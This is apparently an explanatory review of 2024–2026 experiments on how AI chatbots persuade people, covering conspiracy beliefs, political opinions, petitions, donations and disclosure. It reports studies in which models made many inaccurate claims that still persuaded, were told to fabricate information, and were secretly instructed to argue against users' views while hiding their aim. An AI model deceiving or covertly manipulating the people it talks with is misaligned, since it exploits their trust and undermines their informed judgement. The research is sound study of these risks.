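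These results suggest that information persuades, but they do not show that nuance does. The AI used fewer hedges and fewer words expressing certainty than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. In both sets of experiments the model argued for one side, and none of the eight instructions in 2025 asked it to admit doubts or set out the case against its position. Replying to a person's objections is similar to raising and answering them in writing, but nobody tested the effect of those replies separately.

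### Removing facts from conversations about conspiracies

Other researchers have removed information instead of adding it. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that people who believed a conspiracy theory became much less confident in it after talking with an AI model. Each person named a theory and explained why they believed it, and the model answered those reasons.

To find out why this worked, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested different versions of the conversation on 1,290 Americans. Beforehand, participants rated their confidence in the theory at 82 out of 100 on average.

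| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. The model in that version still told people that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks and the first responders. This is close to a direct test of emotional appeals against factual ones, and the factual ones were much more persuasive. However, the instruction removed facts, sources and logical reasoning together, so the result doesn't show which of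 them mattered. Also, conspiracy theories are beliefs about what happened, so evidence bears on them more directly than on moral opinions.

The version with short replies is the best available test of length on its own. It halved the AI's words, from 1,226 to 588 per conversation, and cut its claims from 26 to 18, yet it lowered belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the longer version, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. If each claim lowered belief by 0.30 points, losing eight or nine claims should have made the short version's effect about 2.6 points smaller.

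The slope of 0.30 came from political opinions and may not apply to conspiracy theories. Even so, the result suggests that cutting words does no harm if the most relevant evidence is kept. When the model had to be brief, it kept most of its rebuttals and mainly dropped friendly remarks and expressions of common ground. The experiment with the debaters had tighter limits of about 350 words, which would have left less room for evidence.

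A second experiment, with 903 people, replaced the conversation with one message that answered each person's own reasons. The message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else, so most of the effect doesn't require back-and-forth. An essayist can't answer each reader's own reasons, but can find out which reasons are most common.

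Costello and colleagues cite a similar result on voting. In experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, AI canvassers became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts.

### True and false claims

The claims that persuaded people were often wrong. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the fact-checker rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training averaged 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

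Participants hardly noticed false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). The number of *accurate* claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that false claims worked about as well as true ones.

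When the researchers told one model in 2025 to use fabricated information, it persuaded people no better than when it had the ordinary information instruction. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying gives a persuader an advantage. Most likely, models start to make mistakes when they have to produce so many facts, and people who can't check the facts are persuaded by them anyway. The research therefore gives writers little reason to expect that accuracy will make them more persuasive, at least with readers who never discover the errors.

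### How long the change lasts

A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This is slightly less than the half of the newspaper op-eds' effect that remained, though the participants and issues were different.

Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A shift of nearly 2 points that lasts for months after one conversation of about 15 minutes is notable, but about 85% of the AI's original effect had disappeared.

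The 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories seem to have had a longer-lasting effect, since Costello and colleagues report no substantial decline after two months. Perhaps people who learn why a piece of evidence is wrong rarely hear it defended again, while news and conversation gradually return political opinions to where they were. These experiments did not test that explanation.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

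Information has less of an advantage when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate website.

In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 people, the models followed one of eight strategies. On average, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

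| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A free combination of all the others | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Getting the person to agree to small commitments, then larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but produced the fewest signatures. The emotional strategy, which used vivid images and moral outrage, had an effect on signing of somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points, which was larger than the effect of facts but not unusual among the strategies. Across strategies, the more people said they had learned, the more their attitudes had changed (*r* = 0.85), but how much they said they had learned was unrelated to whether they signed.

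Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters don't need more reasons and may only need prompting. Campaigners often want existing supporters to act, while essayists want to convince everyone else, which could explain why they disagree about what works. The differences between strategies were fairly small, and even the facts persuaded many people to sign.

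Facts about what a donation would achieve were effective in raising money. In the last of the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, people given such facts about Save the Children by a model donated 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

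### When people know what the persuader wants

Most of these models did not disclose that their purpose was to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that mattered. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 issues with the same fact-based chatbot, which argued on behalf of a campaign. Earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade on these issues.

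| What participants saw | Shift (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label stating that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned nothing new from the plain label, since 98–99% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the AI's aim and instructions halved its persuasive effect. People who saw them argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were no angrier.

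Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds and found a much smaller loss of 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Their margin of error allows for a loss of up to 6 points, so the two results may not conflict. The disclosures also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, and people may have objected to the concealment more than to the attempt at persuasion.

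Readers of an opinion piece know that its author wants to convince them, so the shifts of 10 to 14 points for chatbots with a hidden aim may overstate how much the same facts would persuade people in print.

### Persuasion outside the paid conversation

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part and chose the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, for some of them, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

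Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about it at the end of the study moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations among participants whose chatbot had not raised the subject before. The covert arguments shifted support for a proposal of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

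The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though people were paid to use the chatbot at least ten times a week and new features encouraged them to discuss economics.

But the rarity of these mentions doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people the chatbot reached because of its secret instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion full of information. In the conversations with the secret instruction, the chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words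 from the chatbot in the open conversation.

The covert messages were short, but they aren't a fair test of short messages in general, because the chatbot inserted them into conversations about something else, was instructed not to press the point, and had often delivered them weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opportunity for such a conversation within a day of that survey, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall effect. A short post that argues openly could be considerably more persuasive, provided people stop to read it.
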